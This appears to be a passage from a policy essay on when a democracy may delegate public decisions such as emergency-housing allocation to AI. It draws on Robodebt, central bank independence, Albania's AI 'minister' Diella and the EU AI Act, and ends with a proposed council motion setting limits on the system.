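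An officer may have the authority to disagree with a tool and still think it unwise. Caseworkers using the Home Office's immigration tool, for instance, have to explain their decision only when they reject its recommendation. During Robodebt, according to the Commission, a department's senior lawyer didn't warn her executives about the legal risk because she knew they didn't want such advice. The Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to raise problems and an obligation for managers to respond. In the housing office, the requirement to give reasons could be the same whether an officer agrees or disagrees, and her overrides should not count against her targets.

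Reviewers whose dissent is protected should still be supervised. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who answers only for speed, or for departing from the list, has the wrong incentive.

A 98% rate of agreement might mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. The council could test its reviewers by putting some deliberately mistaken rankings among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any of them from taking effect. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays and counting how many the screeners notice. If the reviewers caught only three in fifty, the councillors would know that human review was mostly a formality.

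Even a good reviewer sees one family at a time, and a fault may be visible only across hundreds of files. If eleven officers each move one woman up the list because she had been afraid to call the police, they correct eleven rankings, but the system will keep making the same mistake with the next woman. Robodebt similarly continued while tribunal members set aside one debt after another. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions when they raise significant points of law or policy, so that a ruling for one person could help others with the same complaint. A housing office can similarly record why officers override the list and send those reasons each month to someone who can have the system changed or switched off.

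## What a democracy may delegate, and on what terms

Suppose the city holds a referendum and, after a fair campaign, 60% of voters choose to let the housing system allocate every room in emergency housing. The residents knew the system's record when they voted. The professor could previously object that the council was giving away a power that belonged to the residents, but this time the residents made the decision themselves. If she still objects on democratic grounds, she seems to be opposing a decision that was made democratically.

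Every democracy leaves some public decisions to people outside its elected bodies. Judges send people to prison and central bankers raise the cost of mortgages, and voters can't dismiss either of them for an unpopular decision. If those delegations are acceptable, a critic of delegating decisions to AI has to explain why that one isn't.

### Central banks and courts

Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in the Bank of England Act 1998. The Act requires the Bank to keep prices stable, which the Treasury currently defines as 2% inflation. The Bank publishes the minutes of its meetings and how each member voted. If inflation is more than one percentage point off the target, the governor must write to the chancellor to explain why. The Treasury can give the Bank orders for a short time in an extreme economic crisis, and Parliament can repeal the Act.

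The Bank's economists may know more than ministers do, but that alone would justify taking their advice rather than making the Bank independent. The usual argument for independence is that a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom and leave the inflation to its successor. A government's promise of low inflation is more believable once it has given up control of interest rates.

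Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for delegating power to an independent agency in *Unelected Power* (2018). Legislators should delegate only when they can state the goal clearly enough to monitor whether the agency meets it, society's preferences about the goal are reasonably settled, and politicians would have trouble keeping their own promises about it. The agency should not have to make major choices about values or about who gets what.

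The housing system might satisfy the condition about promises, since councillors may be tempted to favour families in their own wards. But it fails the last condition, because the whole purpose of a housing list is to decide who gets what. The difference from interest rates is one of degree, since higher rates also hurt people with mortgages and help people with savings. Still, the Bank doesn't choose between individual savers and borrowers, and it doesn't set its own target.

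Courts choose between particular people, but they decide only the cases that someone brings to them, apply law that others have made, and give reasons that a higher court can examine. If a legislature dislikes how judges have read a statute, it can usually change the statute for future cases. A ruling on the constitution is much harder to undo, and Americans have amended their constitution to reverse the Supreme Court only a handful of times. The European Central Bank's mandate is also hard to change, because it is set out in treaties that can be amended only if every member state agrees.

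These delegations have a limited mandate, stated aims and published reasons, and somebody else can end or change them, though not always easily. The power to end a mandate is different from the power to reverse each decision made under it. Parliament still controls the Bank even if it leaves interest rates alone for years, because it can change the law. So the professor need not insist that residents approve every list. But the referendum gave the system no aims beyond those its contractor had built in, and nobody thought about how to end the arrangement.

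### Authorising what nobody can take back

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that is supposed to justify it. A similar argument applies to a people that votes to give up a power permanently. The reason for respecting the vote is that people should govern themselves, and after the vote they no longer do. The argument is stronger for a people than for one person, because in twenty years the vote will bind many people who were too young to take part in it.

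A defender of the referendum can point out that constitutions bind later generations too, and that people sometimes have good reasons to limit their own future choices. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But he knew what the danger was and roughly how long it would last, and the sailors could untie him afterwards. A constitution that protects elections and free speech also helps later generations govern themselves, which a permanent transfer of housing policy to a machine would not do.

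Few governments would make such a transfer openly. More likely, the council would keep the legal right to take its power back but lose the ability to use it. Suppose twelve officers can rank families without the system, the council needs six to run the service by hand, and each year a fifth of those still able to do it leave or forget how. After *t* years, 12 × 0.8ᵗ remain, which is about 6.1 after three years and 4.9 after four. The residents could vote to end the arrangement at any time, but from the fourth year doing so would leave families without a working service.

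### In our name

In *A Public Conception of Political Authority*, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that even free consent to just rules is not enough for legitimate political authority. They discuss Exodus 24, in which Moses reads out the Book of the Covenant and the Israelites promise to obey. On the traditional interpretation, the Israelites promised before they knew the rules, presuming that rules from God would be just. They consented, and each could have had an equal say in the decision. Dorfman and Harel still call the arrangement tyrannical, because the authority made the rules *for* the Israelites and not *in their name*.

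In Dorfman and Harel's view, a political authority must decide as the people it governs would from their own perspective, unlike parents and employers, who decide for other people. The governed can then truthfully call the rules their own and bear responsibility for them. Dorfman and Harel think this removes the hierarchy between ruler and ruled, which other theories only try to justify. They consider it necessary for legitimacy, along with minimal justice, citizens whose values do not diverge radically, and effective means of representation.

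The referendum resembles the promise in Exodus, since the residents agreed to follow lists they had not seen. If the mother whom the system ranked ninth asks a resident why, he can tell her that people voted for the system, but not that the ranking reflects what he and his neighbours think matters most, because he doesn't know whether it does. A citizen can more easily say this of the Bank of England's decisions, because an elected government chooses the Bank's target.

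The argument depends heavily on the verdict about Exodus, which many believers would reject. They might say that God's law expressed what they cared about most deeply. The argument may also allow AI to represent citizens. Dorfman and Harel don't think representation requires voting, and they allow a faithful representative to depart from what citizens would have chosen if she interprets their wider outlook correctly. A system that had learned the residents' considered views might then act in their name better than councillors who never asked for them. Today's systems probably can't do this, since the AI agents in the Habermolt experiment seemed to fall back on their models' usual opinions, but better technology might make it possible.

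### A philosopher has one vote

Michael Walzer warned in *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981) against philosophers who want to overrule democratic decisions. Philosophers look for truths that hold everywhere, and try to set aside their own community's opinions to find them. Walzer thinks a people's right to make its laws doesn't depend on knowing such truths, so the people keep that right even when they are wrong. He especially worried that philosophers who couldn't persuade their fellow citizens would persuade judges to impose their conclusions as rights.

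The professor has one of the fifteen votes on the council and one vote in the referendum. She can use good arguments to persuade others, but they don't entitle her to a veto. By the same reasoning, a housing system that finds correct answers has no more right than a philosopher to overrule the residents. But this reasoning doesn't rule out the residents choosing to follow the system.

Walzer does accept some limits on what a people can decide, including that it can't give up its right to decide in the future or exclude some of its members from deciding. So the professor can say that a permanent delegation would be illegitimate however many people voted for it. She has to persuade the residents to accept most other restrictions, but she has a stronger claim when a restriction is needed to keep the delegation reversible, as retaining trained officers plainly is.

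### Danaher's four remedies

Danaher considers four ways to keep people involved in decisions without losing the benefits of algorithms, but he doubts that any would be enough by itself.

One is human review. He notes that some legal scholars would also require notice that a system has been used on someone, a hearing where that person can examine the evidence and the system's logic, and appeal to an impartial judge. He objects that some systems are too complex for anyone to review. If experts can review a system, citizens and courts would have to rely on them, and rule by algorithm would become rule by people who know more. The evidence on reviewers is another reason for doubt. But reviewing a decision doesn't always require understanding the software. The Allegheny call screeners were less likely to follow faulty scores because they knew about the child's case, and a housing officer who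 has spoken to the mother has similar knowledge of her case.

Danaher had earlier proposed cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, brain stimulation or implants that help people take in more information and reason with less bias. If everyone could use them, ordinary citizens might catch up with experts. He came to think that this wouldn't help with a system that even the cleverest people can't understand. The technology would also have to work, reach people who aren't rich, and come with a great deal of public education, so it isn't a practical option for a council choosing a housing system now.

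The engineer Steve Mann proposes that citizens watch the authorities, which he calls sousveillance. A claimant who records her interview has evidence if an official later misreports it. Danaher replies that recording devices only collect data, and people still can't understand a decision that came from a network of algorithms. He is right about opacity but may dismiss sousveillance too quickly. Robodebt did its damage because officials hid a simple calculation and misled investigators. Good records of what officials knew would have done more to stop it than a better understanding of algorithms.

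The last remedy is a personal AI assistant that helps someone understand the systems that affect her. Danaher expected companies and governments to keep most of the advantage because they control the large datasets. Most people would also have to trust an assistant that somebody else had designed. He also worried that if working well with a computer requires deferring to it, giving everyone an assistant could make people more passive. When he wrote, teams of people and computers played the best chess, but top-ranked players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often.

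He also considers merging human minds with computers, which he calls fanciful. He prefers to combine legal rules with enhancement. The law would require systems that people can review, and enhancement, which could include partnerships with machines, would stop the reviewers from becoming a new elite. He was pessimistic because he doubted that suitable enhancements would arrive in time. Chatbots have since made one form of assistance cheap and common, so we can now ask whether it helps.

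### Do assistants help people contest decisions?

The best evidence comes from complaints about banks and other financial companies. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin analysed more than a million complaints to an American consumer agency between 2015 and 2024. Complaints apparently written with a language model were more likely to win some relief from the company. People who use chatbots may differ from those who don't, but controlled experiments suggested that clearer, more persuasive writing partly explained the difference in results.

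Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2023 Felicity Harber represented herself in a British tax tribunal, appealing against a penalty for not telling the tax authority that she owed tax. She cited nine earlier decisions, but AI had invented all of them. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this, and she lost for other reasons. DoNotPay, an American company that sold a "robot lawyer", became known for a chatbot that its founder said had overturned 160,000 parking tickets. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its legal product performed as well as a human lawyer.

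None of this shows that an assistant helps someone challenge a decision that a government made with AI. A bank can settle a complaint by paying the customer, but the council has only eight rooms, so if every family sends a better letter, the same number will still be refused. An assistant also can't discover that the council attached another household's records to the mother's file unless she can get the file. It could help her ask for the file and explain it when it arrives, which would help someone who can't afford a solicitor. The council could measure how much this helps by offering an assistant to a random half of refused applicants and comparing how many in each half got a mistake corrected.

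### Seven limits and what they cost

The arguments against unchecked advice support seven limits on delegating public decisions to AI. All seven have drawbacks, and in emergency housing some of those drawbacks affect families.

Elected bodies should make the value choices, because a good forecasting record can't show how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Erman, interviewed in IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, finds it very difficult to see how AI could legislate with democratic legitimacy. But administrative software can contain value choices too, so the council has to look for them. Making these choices openly is slow and unpleasant, because councillors must say how much weight to give a disabled man spending the winter in a car compared with a woman in danger. They may also choose badly, or choose what a prejudiced majority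 wants.

A statute should authorise the system and state its purpose. Otherwise contractors and officials can acquire power that nobody gave them. Abiri similarly recommends that institutions which a community already recognises as authoritative should set the rules for AI. He notes that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, may improve those decisions without justifying the company's power to make them. Robodebt had no statutory authority, because Australian law did not allow debts based on averaged income and officials went ahead without asking Parliament to change it. If they had asked, they would have had to describe the method in public. But legislation takes time, and a statute that described a particular model would soon be out of date, so it is better for the statute to fix the purpose, the permitted data and the official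 who must answer for the results.

An expiry date answers the objection that people can't authorise what they can't take back. A system set up under an ordinary law continues until somebody gathers enough support to stop it, but if the law has an expiry date, the system's supporters have to win another vote and new voters get a say. Suppliers will probably charge more for a short contract, and officers will find it harder to plan. Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005, though some lapsed in 2020.

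Independent audits address opacity and reliance on the supplier's own experts. An auditor can test the system for hidden biases and check whether it follows the priorities the council set. She needs access to the system and freedom to publish her findings, and someone other than the contractor must hire her. Her fee is money that could have paid for rooms. Residents who can't follow her methods will have to trust her, so Danaher's worry about experts remains. The council could reduce it by letting a tenants' union appoint someone to repeat the tests.

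Several competing advisers protect the council from repeating one model's mistakes and from depending on one company. They also help with human review. Suppose two systems each judge correctly whether a household is in immediate danger in 900 of 1,000 cases, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 810 cases and both wrong in 10, and will disagree in the other 180. Officers can then concentrate on those 180. If they are right in a proportion *q* of them, the total number of correct decisions is

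810 + 180*q*

The total is more than 900 whenever *q* is above one half. If officers get 70% of the disputed cases right, it is 936. Spending half an hour on each disputed case takes 90 hours, while spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 cases takes about 167.

The council has to pay for two systems, and it gains less if they share mistakes. If each system makes 100 mistakes and 50 of them are shared, the officers will see only 100 disagreements and will miss the 50 cases that both systems get wrong. The council also has to make sure that the two products don't run on the same underlying model.

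Officers need to stay able to decide cases themselves, or the power to revoke the system's role becomes a formality. Keeping that ability also meets Mill's worry about people who stop exercising their judgement. The simplest method is to have officers decide one case in ten without the system. If they are right 80% of the time and the system 90%, this causes ten extra mistakes in every 1,000 cases, a heavy burden on the ten families affected. The officers could instead write down their own assessment of one file in ten before they see the system's. They would still get the practice, and the council could use the better answer, so the main drawback would be the time the officers spend.

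Finally, people need the power to refuse a recommendation without penalty. This answers the objection that an official who formally makes the decision may only be there to take the blame. Some officers will use the power badly, as in the test where overrides left the council with fifty fewer correct decisions. Supervisors should therefore still check officers' decisions for accuracy, but check agreements as carefully as refusals. The council needs the same freedom in its dealings with suppliers. Abiri adds that a successful challenge should change the rules as well as the individual result.

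### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would be his minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would independently assess each bid for a government contract and help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella was already a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that the state's information agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

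Rama's argument was about commitment, much like the argument for independent central banks. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, and that fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins". In Global Finance, Klodiana Beshku of the University of Tirana asked why it was so impossible to find an honest minister, and who would be accountable if Diella made a mistake.

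Diella never legally became a minister. The German broadcaster DW reported that the decree appointing the 16-member cabinet did not list it, and that Rama himself received responsibility for setting it up and running it. According to the version of the report on Vox News, the constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons. Fortune (2025) reported that Diella nevertheless "addressed" parliament that month. Opposition members feared that the project would help the government hide corruption.

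Thirty-nine of them asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned Diella. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the Court found the decrees were not general rules of the kind it could review in this procedure, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. The Court described Diella as a software platform without legal personality, used as a tool to process procurement data. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

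The Court ruled against the opposition but also rejected much of what Rama had announced. It held that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. It called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. As *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports, the Court also held that the official who has the legal power remains accountable for anything done through AI.

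Diella's work seems to have been much more modest than the announcement suggested. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video message in Diella's voice that the government presented in November 2026. The message claimed more than three million interactions with the public and help in issuing over 160,000 documents, and said that Diella had been given the task of transforming procurement. Rama now calls Diella a servant that takes on part of the administration's work, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*.

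As Rama first described it, the project would have broken most of the limits. Judging a bid means weighing price against quality, local jobs and risk, and nobody said that parliament would set those weights. The legal basis was a decree assigning responsibility to the prime minister, which the Court did not consider enough to create new powers. The decree's reported terms included no expiry date.

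The case for independent audit is especially strong because others besides prosecutors need to know whether the builder can be trusted. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that, a year after the announcement, the agency that had developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The allegation may be false, and it doesn't show that anyone misused Diella. But software can still favour a bidder if someone who takes bribes writes the criteria or prepares the data.

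McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) records that Rama also announced 83 AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. If they all came from one source, they would not be competing advisers, and one mistake could mislead the whole governing party. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for Diella, has sued, saying she agreed to appear on e-Albania but not as a minister. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that her contract ended on 31 December 2025, and that the government called her claim absurd but welcomed a court decision. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but would hear the case. Voters could have a similar complaint if they authorised a system for one purpose and the government used it for another, so a statute should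 state the purpose.

A Diella that only helps people find forms raises few of these objections. If it also assesses bids and officials routinely adopt its assessments, it becomes much more like the original proposal, whatever its legal status.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of these limits into law for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and the preamble mentions housing assistance. A system like the council's would probably count as high-risk if the city were in the EU.

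Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties protect part of an officer's power to refuse the system's advice, but they don't expressly guarantee that she will have enough time to do so or that she won't lose her bonus for it.

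Article 86 applies to people who are significantly affected by a decision based on such a system and think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They have the right to a clear explanation from the organisation that made the decision, covering the system's role and the decision's main elements. The mother could use this right to learn how much the ranking had mattered, but not to demand that the council justify the system as a whole. None of these articles reserves value choices to elected bodies, sets an expiry date or requires a second adviser.

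Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponement appears to include the rules for classifying them. A resident probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

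### The motion rewritten

The professor can now offer the council a motion to vote for. The motion keeps the system and gives officers a reason to look hardest at the cases where they can do the most good. A list no longer takes effect by default but needs support, and the whole arrangement ends unless members renew it. The motion also includes a short emergency power, because families can't wait while councillors argue.

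> 1. The council will set the priorities for emergency housing by public vote each year. It will decide how to weigh danger against disability, and how many unnecessary placements it would accept to avoid leaving one household in danger. No supplier may change these priorities.
> 2. Officers may use AI systems only to recommend placements, and only while a statute permits it. The head of housing will answer to the council for every placement.
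> 3. Two suppliers, whose systems run on different models, will assess each household separately. Officers will examine every case in which the two disagree.
> 4. For one file in ten, officers will record their own assessment before they see either recommendation.
> 5. Officers may reject any recommendation. They will give brief reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and rejections will not count against their targets. The council may end either contract without paying a fee.
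> 6. No list will take effect until eight members have voted for it. If they have not voted by Friday evening, the head of housing may place households for up to seven days and must report each placement to the council.
> 7. Every household refused a room will be told the main reasons and what part the systems played. It may ask for a new decision within three days from an officer who has the power to change the result.
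> 8. An auditor appointed by the council will test both systems every year and publish the results. The tenants' union may appoint someone to repeat the tests.
> 9. This motion will expire after two years unless eight members vote to renew it after the latest audit has been published.
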